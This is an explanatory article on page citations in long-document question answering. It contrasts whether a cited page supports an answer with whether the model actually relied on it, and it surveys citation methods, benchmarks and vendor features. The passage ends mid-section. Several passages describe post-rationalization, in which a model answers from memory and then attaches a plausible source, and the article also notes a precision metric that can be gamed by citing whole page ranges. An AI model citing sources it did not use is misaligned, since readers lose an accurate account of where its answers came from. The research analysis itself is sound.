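# Page Citations in Long-Document Question Answering: Whether They Help People Check Answers and Whether They Show What the Model Used

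## What a page citation could show

Long-document question answering is the task of answering a question from a document of tens or hundreds of pages, such as an annual report, a contract or a technical manual. The system is now usually a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage. Many of these systems print page numbers beside the answer as citations. A citation points from a statement in the answer to a page, passage, sentence or region of the document. A reader may take a page citation to mean that the page supports the answer, that opening the page would expose a mistake, or that the model found the answer there. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

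*A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (Tong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a function that takes a question, a set of documents and a limit on computation, and returns an answer and, optionally, a list of evidence sources. Long documents are hard partly because there is more to search. Small print and charts also lose detail when a system shrinks pages or converts them to text, and the facts an answer needs may be many pages apart, so finding one relevant page may not be enough.

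Test collections show how long these documents can be. *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) describes MMLongBench-Doc as having 1,082 questions about 135 PDF documents averaging 47.5 pages. *XL-DocBench* (2026) includes documents of up to 2,303 pages. At two minutes a page, checking an answer by reading everything would take about an hour and a half for the average MMLongBench-Doc file and nearly two working weeks for the longest one in XL-DocBench, which would remove much of the reason for using a model. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) start from this difficulty in *L-CiteEval*, where they ask models to support each statement with a citation.

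With page citations, a reader can check an answer by reading a page or two instead of the whole document. But a reader who opens only the cited page will miss any other page that contradicts it. For about a fifth of the questions in MMLongBench-Doc, the correct response is that the document does not contain the answer, and no single page can show that.

In an invented example, a company publishes a 40-page report. A table on page 17 gives this year's capital spending (money spent on buildings, machines and other lasting assets) as $48 million, and the text on page 31 repeats the figure. Page 4 gives last year's figure, $40 million. Someone asks how much capital spending rose, and the model answers 20%, citing pages 4 and 17. The answer is right, because the increase of $8 million is 20% of $40 million. But no page prints "20%", and no single page contains both of the numbers needed to calculate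 it. About a third of the questions in MMLongBench-Doc also need more than one page.

### Memory, context and retrieval

The 20% could have reached the answer in more than one way. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts text well. The parameters end up storing a good deal of factual knowledge, which researchers call parametric memory, or just memory. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) points out two limits on it. Memory doesn't cover events after the model's training, and even large models are poor at retaining facts that their training text rarely mentions. So the chance of an answer from memory depends on the document. A famous company's accounts may have been widely reported before the model's training ended, while a small private firm's accounts probably never appeared in the training text.

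The other source is the context, the text the model can read when it answers: the instructions, the question and whatever part of the document someone has supplied. Even when it has the report, the model can still draw on memory, and a reader can't tell from the finished sentence which source a number came from.

Some systems put the whole document into the context. Others use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a search step selects passages for the model to answer from. About 80% of the methods that Tong and colleagues survey involve a retrieval step. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) notes that RAG does not produce citations by itself; a designer has to add a mechanism for them. RAG does limit which pages the model can have used. If the search step returns only pages 4 and 31 of the company report, the model cannot have taken the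 $48 million from page 17, even if it cites that page.

### Three questions about one citation

A page citation could show that the cited text supports the answer, meaning that the text, read by itself, backs the statement. Pages 4 and 17 together support "20%", but page 17 alone does not because it lacks last year's figure. Pages 4 and 31 would support it equally well. Anyone with the report and the answer can check this without using the model.

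Whether a citation helps a person check an answer depends on the reader and the layout of the page, as well as on whether the page supports the answer. If the table on page 17 has sixty rows, a sentence on page 31 that gives the same figure may be much quicker to verify. If the model had answered 25% and cited pages 4 and 17, the pages would not support the answer, but the citation would still be very useful, because a reader who opened both pages and did the sum would find the error. A reader who felt reassured by the two page numbers and opened neither page would gain nothing from them.

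A page citation could show that the model relied on the page, meaning that the cited text helped cause the model to produce the statement. Reliance depends on how the model arrived at its answer, and it can arrive at the same words in quite different ways.

| How the model reached "20%" | Pages it cited | Do those pages support the answer? | Did the model rely on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took $40 million from page 4 and $48 million from page 17 | 4 and 17 | Yes | Yes |
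| Took $40 million from page 4 and $48 million from page 31 | 4 and 17 | Yes | On page 4 only |
| Recalled "up 20%" from a news article in its training text | 4 and 17 | Yes | No |
| Took $40 million from page 4 and $48 million from page 17 | 17 | In part | Yes |

The news-article case is the troublesome one because the answer is correct and the citation passes every check of support, yet the report played no part in producing the number. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) give a medical example in which a model recalls a drug interaction from training and cites a document that happens to confirm it. They distinguish "Could this source support the claim?" from "Did this source cause the claim?"

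The easiest way to see what reliance adds is to imagine a change in the report. If it had given this year's spending as $50 million, the right answer would have been 25%. A model working from pages 4 and 17 would have answered 25%, while one repeating the news article would still have answered 20% and might still have cited those pages. People disagree about whether this should concern a reader who has already confirmed the answer on the page.

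### Where the distinctions come from

Research on whether sources support what a system writes developed largely separately from research on whether explanations of a model's behaviour are accurate.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of support. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" when the system supplies passages P with it and an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, until someone rewrites it to say that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports that statement without giving his age, because the definition allows some arithmetic and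 combining of facts. By the same rule, pages 4 and 17 support the 20% once the statement names the company and the two years.

Rashkin and colleagues admit that such cases are harder to judge. For instance, adding up the running times of three films to get the length of *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy requires the reader to know which films belong to it. They also distinguish between whether a source supports a statement and whether the statement is true. If the company's report misprinted its spending, "according to the report, it rose 20%" would still pass. The test also doesn't cover how the system arrived at the statement.

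Whether a citation shows what the model used is a question for research on explaining models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They considered it dangerous to conflate the two. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a judge may be worse off with a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning than with an obviously bad explanation.

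They also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in its input as an explanation. It highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would do better at their task because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, but the highlights don't show how the model works. Similarly, if a model tended to cite pages that seemed out of place when it was wrong, its citations would help people catch mistakes even if it hadn't relied on any of those pages.

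Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. Comparing the explanation with human-made correct answers does not measure faithfulness either, because those answers show what people think the model should have used. The same problem applies to benchmarks in which annotators mark the evidence pages (the pages a question requires), since a model may cite all of these pages without having used any. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because they expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful everywhere.

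By 2023 the word "attribution" was used for both ideas. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate names. A corroborative attribution points to a source that backs the output. It does not depend on the model, since the same sources would corroborate the same sentence from a different model. A contributive attribution points to a source that influenced the model, meaning that the model would have produced different content if its training text had not included that source. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if, without it in the training text, the model could have said only "at least 3,000 kilometres". It did not contribute if the model would have said 3,475,000 metres instead, since the content is the same.

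Worledge and colleagues define contributive attribution only for training documents. The definition extends naturally to pages in the context, where the test is what the same model would have answered without the page. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applies both of Worledge and colleagues' terms, contributive and corroborative attribution, to citations of retrieved passages.

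Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) brought the two lines of research together in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They treat a citation that a model writes along with its answer as a self-explanation, the model's own account of where the answer came from, which may be inaccurate. The conference version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. Neither support nor reliance is therefore sufficient alone. If a model used page 17 and cited only that page for the 20%, it relied on its source, but the citation is not faithful in this sense because the page does not fully support the claim.

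The opposite failure is post-rationalization, in which a model attaches a plausible source to a statement it produced without that source. Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany. One document in its context says so, and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers from memory and then cites either document, the citation is post-rationalized. It is correct if the model cites the document about the capital, and wrong if it cites the one about nightlife because the word "Berlin" occurs there. Abbas and colleagues use the term only for correct citations. Both papers are concerned with answers from memory, but a model does much the same thing if it takes the $48 million from page 31 of a repetitive document and then cites page 17.

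Wallat and colleagues concede that their causal condition is abstract and that no single test can show whether a citation meets it. They describe two expectations for a faithful citation. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer or the evidence for it. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. They tested the second expectation on one model by inserting words from its answers into other passages.

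### Several measurements called faithfulness

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Schreieder and colleagues reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found that 75% referred to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, with some papers using more than one term. "Faithfulness" is the most confusing term, because many benchmarks use it to mean support.

In *Ragas*, an answer is faithful if its claims can be inferred from the context. A language model splits the answer into statements and judges each one, and the score is the share that pass. The context is everything the model received, so an answer that cited page 9 for the 20% would still get full marks if pages 4 and 17 had been supplied. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a testing tool, DeepEval, with a looser definition, which counts an answer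 as faithful if it does not contradict the context. A model that receives no documents then scores close to perfect, since there is nothing to contradict. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, lists measures of citation quality under "Answer Faithfulness" and warns that an answer can be faithful to a wrong passage.

The naming matters partly because Tang and colleagues draw conclusions about reliance from these scores. They ask in their subtitle whether models "truly leverage context", and they use an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, to check whether the cited chunks support each statement. Because openly available models scored lower, Tang and colleagues suggest that those models tend to answer from what they learned in training. That does not follow, because a model could take the $48 million from page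 31, miscopy the page number as 13, and score badly while depending entirely on the report. A model answering from memory could also cite pages 4 and 17 and score perfectly.

Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, make the same inference. Their "Citation Faithfulness" score is the share of an answer's claims that a language model labels as supported by the cited documents, and they interpret a low score as low reliance on those documents. The score alone cannot provide evidence about reliance, though auditing traces by hand, which they also mention, might.

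*ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited titles match a list of expected ones ("citation fidelity"), and whether removing a source changes the answer or the citations ("resource influence"). Matching the list is a stricter test than supporting the answer. If annotators of the company report had listed pages 4 and 17, a model that cited pages 4 and 31 would get credit for only one of its two pages, even if those two pages fully supported the answer.

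## How systems attach pages to an answer

A system can look for supporting pages after it has written an answer, add citations as it writes, or choose its evidence first and then answer from that. A reader usually can't tell which method a system used, since any of them could produce "20% (pages 4 and 17)". But the order limits what those page numbers could show about which pages the model relied on, because it determines what information was available when the citations were chosen.

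### Citing after the answer

In the simplest arrangement, a model answers the question, and a separate step then adds page numbers to the finished answer without changing its text. That step may be a search program that compares each sentence of the answer with passages in the document, or a language model that picks out supporting passages.

Citations added after the answer is written don't necessarily show which pages the model used. The citing step uses only the answer and the document, so it gives the 20% figure the same citations whether the model recalled it from a news article or worked it out from the report. If the model took the $48 million from page 31, the search may still return page 17 because the wording there is closer to the answer's.

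If a system adds citations after writing its answer, citing cannot make the answer worse. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of producing citations with one model, GLM-4. When GLM-4 read a whole document and cited sentences while answering, its answers scored on average 95% as high for correctness as its answers without citations. Adding the citations afterwards left the answers unchanged, but the extra step makes the user wait longer.

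Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, used an answer-first method as a baseline. An open model, Gemma 3 12B, answered each question, and a search program then matched sentences in the answer to sentences in the documents. The researchers scored the citations with F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a method cites most of the documents that annotators marked and few others. The baseline had no information about what the model had used, yet it had the best document scores in the study on two of three question sets, with 93.74 on ASQA and 82.50 on ExpertQA. High scores are easier to get on ASQA because it supplies fewer than two documents per question on average.

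Yeginbergen and colleagues' system, FullCite, is a hybrid. The model must follow each claim with the name of a document and a word-for-word quotation from it. Models often get a few words of the quotation wrong, so the "post-hoc" version of FullCite searches the named document for the passage that most resembles the quotation. It divides the number of distinct words the two share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and accepts a match at 0.7 or above. Suppose the model quotes "capital spending rose to $48 million" where the report has "capital spending increased to $48 million". The two share five of seven distinct words, or 0.71, so FullCite substitutes the report's wording.

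This measure treats every word alike, so it could pick the wrong sentence when only a figure differs. "Capital spending for the year was $48 million" and "Capital spending for the year was $40 million" share seven of their nine distinct words, so FullCite could match a quotation about this year to a sentence about last year. A reader who looked at the substituted quotation would at least see the wrong number.

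With Qwen3-8B, the matching version was worse at citing the right documents but better at citing the right passages on biomedical questions from BioASQ. Document-level F1 fell from 58.08 to 49.25, while span-level F1 rose from 6.18 to 24.23. Yeginbergen and colleagues describe this as trading document coverage for span precision. Gemma 3 showed the opposite pattern on the same questions, as its document score rose from 36.57 to 43.37 and its span score fell from 28.84 to 20.90. On ASQA, both models improved on both scores.

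So the trade-off is not a general property of matching. Matching only searches inside a document the model has already named, so it cannot change the document score by itself. The changes probably came from retries. When an output contained an invalid citation, FullCite ran the model again up to three times and returned a refusal if every attempt failed.

### Citing while answering

A model can also write the answer and its citations in a single pass. In LongCite, the model receives a question and a document in which software has numbered every sentence. It writes an answer divided into statements, each followed by the number of a supporting sentence or a range such as 6-8. Statements that need no evidence, such as an opening line, can go uncited. Software then looks up the numbers and displays the sentences. To show page numbers as well, a developer would only need to record which page each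 sentence came from.

Existing models did this poorly from instructions alone in 2024, so Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on examples. They used GLM-4 to make the examples, in four steps:

1. GLM-4 read a long document, wrote a question about it and answered the question from the full text.
2. A program cut the document into chunks of 128 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or around a hundred English words. It used each sentence of the answer to search for matching chunks and kept about 40 in all. GLM-4 received these chunks with the question and answer, split the answer into statements and marked which chunks supported each one.
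3. The program added the neighbouring chunks to each cited chunk, so that no sentence was cut off, and GLM-4 picked out the supporting sentences.
4. The program discarded any example in which fewer than 20% of the statements had a citation.

This process produced 44,600 examples from 50,000 documents. LongCite's models learned from these examples to write citations alongside their answers, but GLM-4 had added the citations in the examples after writing the answers. The training taught the models to cite sentences that support a statement, whether or not GLM-4 had used those sentences to write it.

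The last step removes answers with very few citations, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that such answers probably drew on the model's internal knowledge. But this removes only answers that the document mostly fails to support. If GLM-4 had recalled the 20% from memory and the report happened to confirm it, the example would have passed with a full set of citations.

The order of writing also makes it harder to tell whether a model relied on the source it cites. Language models write from left to right, and LongCite puts each citation after its statement. The model has already written "rose 20%" when it writes the citation "17", so the citation can affect only later text. The model may have kept some internal trace of where it found the figure and may use it to choose the citation, but the format doesn't require this.

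Learning to cite seems to change how a model uses a document. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same two base models on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. The models that had learned to cite gave more correct answers, by 7% and 9% on average. When Zhang and colleagues compared answers by hand, they found that the models trained without citations relied more on the beginning of the document, while the citing models used the whole document more evenly. They suggest that the sentence numbers help a model keep track of what it has covered. These results concern how a model uses the document as a whole, and don't show whether a particular cited sentence produced the statement it is attached to.

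Similarly, FullCite's quotations don't show that the quoted sentence shaped the claim before it. An exact quotation from a private company's report does show that the model was using that sentence when it wrote the quotation, because it could hardly have memorised it. In another version of FullCite, software blocks any next token that would depart from the document's text while the model is writing a quotation. Every quotation is therefore genuine, even if the model had not used the document until that point.

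### Choosing the evidence first

In evidence-first designs, one step reads the document and the question and selects passages or pages. Another step receives the selection and writes the answer, and the selection serves as the citation.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. The model first copies out the spans of text relevant to the question, and software drops any span it cannot find in the source. The model then sorts the remaining spans into groups, one for each sentence of the planned answer. Finally, it writes the answer one sentence at a time, choosing the most probable sentence given that sentence's group of spans and the sentences already written. Each sentence cites its own group of spans.

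Annotators checked citations much faster when the system chose its evidence first than when it cited whole documents. The time they took to decide whether the cited text gave full support fell from 59 seconds to 35 for question answering, and from 47 seconds to 22 for summaries of several documents. Much of the saving must come from shorter citations, since the cited text for answers was about 45 times shorter, so the experiment does not show that choosing evidence first saves time in itself. Annotators judged 94.4% of sentences in answers fully supported, against 87.6% with whole-document citations, but for summaries the figure dropped from 89.3% to 79.9%.

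*HierDoc* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to images of pages. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, serves as the page selector. It goes through the document in windows of up to sixteen pages and lists the pages likely to hold evidence, with instructions not to answer the question. In the 40-page company report, it would process pages 1 to 16 and perhaps select page 4, then pages 17 to 32 and select 17 and 31, then the last eight pages and select none. If the list exceeds eight pages, the selector runs again on the chosen pages to shorten the list.

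A parser then divides the chosen pages into regions, such as paragraphs, tables and figures, and a second selector picks the relevant ones. The answer model receives the chosen pages in full, along with cropped images of the chosen regions and their text. It does not receive the rest of the document. If the page selector finds nothing, the system returns "Not answerable" without calling the answer model.

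Gu and colleagues trained the page selector with rewards for choosing the pages annotators had marked and leaving out others. On average, it found 76.9% of the marked pages in MMLongBench-Doc, 75.2% in LongDocURL (another collection of long documents) and 88.4% in SlideVQA (a collection of slide decks). It passed only about two pages per question to later steps, which cannot recover a page it missed.

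### Whether selection secures reliance

Evidence-first systems select their evidence before writing, but their citations may still not show what the model relied on. Slobodkin and colleagues come close to claiming that such citations do show this when they write that the selected details "de facto serve as attributions" because they guide the whole writing process.

HierDoc's page selection, like any retrieval step, sets an upper limit on which pages the answer model could have read, because the model never sees the pages left out. Neither of the other orders rules out any page when the model is given the whole document.

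The limit is looser in Attribute First, then Generate, because its writing step receives the source documents up to the end of the last selected span, with markers around the selected text. Annotators found 109 summary sentences that their citations did not fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the selected span or the one next to it, so the model had apparently used text outside the markers. Annotators also judged a variant that plans and writes in a single call, so the model could see every selected span while writing each sentence.

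In HierDoc, the regions chosen within a page are also an incomplete list of what the answer model used. Showing the model these regions as well as the full pages raised its accuracy by 5.5% in relative terms, but showing it randomly chosen regions raised accuracy by nearly 3%. When Gu and colleagues removed the full pages and left only the regions and their text, accuracy fell, so the model evidently used something from the rest of the page.

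Restricting what the model reads also doesn't stop it from answering from memory. An answer model given only pages 4 and 17 can still repeat the 20% figure from the news article.

The selector reads the whole document and outputs a list of page numbers without explaining why it chose them. Slobodkin and colleagues ask the model to pick out spans that answer the question, so it may already have computed an answer when it picks them. If that answer came from memory, post-rationalization still happens, but at an earlier step, where a reader is less likely to suspect it.

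A selector can also leave out evidence against the answer. Suppose a note on page 38 of the company report restates last year's capital spending as $42 million after an accounting change, which makes the increase about 14%. If the selector passes on only pages 4 and 17, the answer model will correctly calculate 20% from them. The answer is wrong, but the citation is still faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because the pages support the answer and the model relied on them. HierDoc's training would help only if annotators had marked pages like page 38 as evidence.

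Selecting too little of the document can also make answers less correct. In one set-up that Zhang and colleagues tried, GLM-4 read only about 40 sentences that a search had retrieved for the question. Its answers were on average 79% as correct as when it read the whole document without citing. For summaries of government reports, the figure was 44%, since 40 sentences can't cover a long report.

### Pages, chunks, sentences and regions

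All three orders can produce citations of any size. A smaller citation gives the reader less text to search, but it is more likely to leave out something the reader needs.

| Unit cited | What the reader must still search | What the unit may cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The whole page, perhaps including a sixty-row table | Facts on other pages |
| Fixed-length chunk | Around a hundred words, in LongCite's tests | The start or end of a sentence |
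| Sentence | Very little | What "he" or "our method" refers to |
| Region | One paragraph, table or chart | Legends, notes and headings elsewhere on the page |

Models also have more trouble citing small units. In Yeginbergen and colleagues' study, the two models were generally better at naming the right document than at finding the right passage within it. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite sentences, it cited passages averaging 220 tokens, or about six sentences, longer than one of their fixed chunks. Their own trained models averaged about 90 tokens.

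A sentence citation that misses a supporting detail can still be useful if the reader can see the surrounding paragraph. In Slobodkin and colleagues' summaries, the missing details were often right beside the cited text. A system that displays the cited sentence in place on its page shows the reader both the sentence and its surroundings. For a number in a table, citing a region is usually better, provided it includes the column headings. The "48" on page 17 means little without the heading that gives the units as millions of dollars.

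HierDoc counts page images from the start of the file, so its page 17 may have "15" printed at the bottom if the cover and contents page are unnumbered.

### What Anthropic and Google promise

Two large providers document citation features that a developer can switch on. They make quite different claims for them.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to this feature for its Claude models, says in its November 2026 version that the feature provides "the exact passages that support each claim," which is a claim about support. Anthropic's software extracts the text of a PDF and splits it into sentences. Claude cites while answering, much as in LongCite. It writes the citations in a fixed format, and the software converts them into quoted text with page numbers.

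In the May 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic also guaranteed that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". The software copies the quoted text from the document, so a citation cannot lead to a passage that does not exist, but it could still lead to the wrong passage. Some statements may also have no citation. In an example where a developer asks for several values from a document, Anthropic advises checking that each value has at least one citation, because the system does not guarantee it.

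Claude cannot cite images in a PDF, or anything in a scanned document that has no extractable text. If the company report showed its capital spending only in a bar chart, Claude might read the chart correctly but be unable to cite it. The page range in a citation ends at the page after the last one cited. A citation of page 5 therefore starts at 5 and ends at 6, and a developer who displayed both numbers would send readers to a page they didn't need.

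Google makes a stronger claim for File Search, a retrieval tool for its Gemini models. Its September 2026 documentation says citations specify "which parts of your uploaded documents were used to generate the answer". File Search splits files into chunks, finds the chunks closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model. As in HierDoc, retrieval limits what the model can have read, but the model may not use every chunk it receives. The citation contains a file name, source text and sometimes a page number, none of which can show that the chunk affected the answer.

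*Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026) announced page citations for File Search in May 2026 as a way "to improve grounding and transparency". According to Google's documentation, a response "may" include a page number, so applications have to handle responses without one. Unlike Claude's citations, File Search citations can point to images.

### When several agents pass text along

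Some systems divide the work among several agents, which are language models that each have their own task and pass text to one another. One agent might summarise pages 1 to 20 of the company report and another pages 21 to 40, while a third writes the answer from the two summaries. The third agent could then cite page 17 without having been given its text, so the page could have influenced the answer only through the first agent's summary.

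Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the points where citation mistakes enter three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In each system, searcher agents fetch and condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent only against the text it had received. A language model acting as judge looked for passages in an agent's input that supported a sentence in its output. The sentence counted as a hallucination if the input didn't fully support it. It counted as a citation mistake if the support came from input that had no citation, or if the agent had dropped the citations or kept too few of them. They call the first of these mistakes "uncited input reliance", but the judge only compared texts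 and didn't test what the agent had used to write the sentence. On 50 sentences, the judge chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

In a system called AI-Q, agents made few mistakes when they handled one source at a time. Of the snippets that searchers copied from single web pages, 3.8% had a problem. When the searchers summarised several pages together, 62.0% of sentences had a problem, and the figure for the researchers' notes was 70.8%. Combining sources seems to introduce many of the errors, though AI-Q also used a much smaller model for the researcher than for the orchestrator.

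AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sentences, but Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to it. This is partly because much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. The tracing method probably contributes too, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher agent invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, another of the systems, the final report sometimes cited an agent's internal notes, which readers could not open.

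Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs on AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original snippets, and the other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to almost 70%, while the quality of the reports stayed about the same. The test used 50 questions and the standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Using the snippets also raised the share of relevant citations from 87.6% to 94.1%, perhaps because the orchestrator now received the sources' original wording.

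## Measuring whether the cited page supports the answer

Hirsch and colleagues reported the share of claims supported by their citations, but any such figure depends on how researchers judge support. They can compare the cited pages with a list of evidence pages that annotators drew up beforehand, or they can ask a model whether the cited text supports the statement. Both methods produce scores called precision, recall and F1, but the definitions differ, so the same citation can get half marks under the first method and full marks under the second.

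### Comparing citations with a list

Suppose annotators have marked pages 4 and 17 of the company report as the evidence for the 20% rise in capital spending. Precision is the share of cited pages that the annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked pages that the model cited. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. A model that cited all 40 pages would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.05 and its F1 about 0.1. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) calls this kind of measure "citation overlap".

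If the model cites page 17, which is one of the two pages the annotators listed, and page 22, which is irrelevant, it has one correct page out of two cited and two listed, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Citing pages 4 and 31 also scores 0.5 on all three, even though those pages fully support the answer. The annotators recorded one set of pages that is enough to answer the question, and the scoring treats it as the only one. A low score can therefore mean either that the citation is bad or that the same information appears on other pages of the document.

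Annotators could instead list every sufficient set of pages and score the model against the closest set. For a long document, they would have to search the whole text again for each question.

Comparing a model's citations with the annotators' list can also reveal a mistake that reading the cited pages cannot. If the annotators had listed page 38, which contains the restated figure for last year, a model that cited only pages 4 and 17 would score lower on recall.

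### Having a model read the cited text

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE that needs no list of evidence. Models answer its 3,000 questions from 100-word passages and cite up to three passages for each statement. An entailment model called TRUE then checks the citations.

A statement scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and TRUE classifies it as entailed by all its cited passages joined together. Otherwise it scores 0. Precision is scored separately for each citation. A citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement. A citation scores 1 for precision if the statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant.

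Under these rules, pages 4 and 31 of the company report get full marks, assuming the entailment model can do the arithmetic. Pages 17 and 22 score 0 because even together they don't contain last year's figure.

Gao and colleagues wanted to allow redundant citations, since people often cite several sources for an important claim. ALCE's rules allow them for the statement "capital spending was $48 million", which pages 17 and 31 each support alone. But when a model cites pages 4, 17 and 31 for the 20% figure, neither page 17 nor page 31 is enough by itself, and the answer still has full support if either one is removed. ALCE therefore counts both as irrelevant, and precision falls to a third. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect partial support.

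*ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar error in sentences that make two claims. If one passage supports the whole sentence and another supports only the second claim, ALCE marks the second passage as redundant, although it is reasonable to cite. ALiiCE splits the sentence into separate claims and checks each one. It also points out that the joined passages can be too long for the entailment model, which may lose part of the evidence. The risk is greater with page citations, since a full page is usually several times as long as one of ALCE's passages.

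Zhang and colleagues changed the rules for LongBench-Cite, the 1,000-question benchmark on which they tested their LongCite models. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, gives a statement 1 for recall if its citations fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it. A citation scores 1 for precision if it supports at least part of the statement. If a statement has no citation, GPT-4o decides whether it needed one, so that a model doesn't lose marks for phrases like "In summary".

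| Pages cited for "20%" | Match with the list (4 and 17) | ALCE | LongBench-Cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 17 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| 4 and 31 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| 17 and 22 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 4, 17 and 31 | 0.67 / 1 / 0.8 | 0.33 / 1 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Each cell gives precision, recall and F1, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

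LongBench-Cite's precision is easy to exploit, because a model that cited "pages 1 to 40" as a single range for every statement would get full marks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the average length of the cited text. They think longer citations gave some commercial models an unfair advantage in summarising government reports. On that task, GLM-4's citations averaged 188 tokens, compared with 86 for one LongCite model.

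None of these scores measures whether the answer is good, so benchmarks need a separate score for correctness. When Gao and colleagues copied the top search result as the answer and cited it, they got almost perfect citation scores. In the company report, the answer "capital spending this year was $48 million", citing page 17, would also get a perfect citation score, even though it doesn't tell the reader how much spending rose.

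*L-CiteEval* keeps ALCE's approach but uses an entailment model built for longer texts. It has 2,080 samples from 11 tasks, with contexts of about 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Its results suggest that a model's answer score may be a poor guide to the quality of its citations. On questions about single documents, GPT-4o's answers had a recall of 70.4% against the reference answers, compared with 60.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, but their citation F1 scores were 33.5 and 6.0.

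Tang and colleagues made many of the long contexts by adding unrelated text to shorter documents. They filtered out additions that shared many names with the original, so the supporting facts are unlikely to appear twice. A real annual report is harder because it may repeat the right figure on several pages and print last year's figure beside it.

### How well the judges agree with people

To test the judges, Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,064 statements and 909 citations by hand, taken from answers by three models. GPT-4o's recall labels matched theirs for 75.0% of statements, or 80.2% when partial support counted as no support. ALCE's method matched for 64.7%. For precision, GPT-4o's labels matched for 88.8% of citations and ALCE's for 47.4%, slightly below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

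ALCE's precision figure partly reflects its different rules. The annotators followed the LongBench-Cite standard, under which a partly supporting citation counts as relevant, while ALCE may count the same citation as irrelevant even when TRUE's output is correct. Gao and colleagues had reported a strong correlation between ALCE's scores and human judgements, but they used short passages and their own definitions.

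Even a judge that agrees with people fairly often can produce quite different totals. These are the F1 scores for the same citations:

| Model | People | GPT-4o | ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 82.6 | 67.4 | 42.0 |
| LongCite-9B | 75.8 | 63.6 | 47.1 |
| GLM-4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 30.8 |

GPT-4o ranked the models in the same order as people did, but its scores were 12 to 15 points lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to cited sentences with unclear references such as "he" or "our method", which people could evidently interpret more easily. ALCE reversed people's order for the top two models. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared directly, and a claim such as "two-thirds of citations are good" means little unless it names the judge. Small differences between models may not mean much either.

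### Right answers with the wrong evidence

A benchmark can also require both the answer and its evidence to be right. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for long PDFs. It has 1,897 questions about 711 documents in English and Chinese, which average 40.6 pages and cover seven fields, including finance, law and medicine. About half of the questions come with more than one document.

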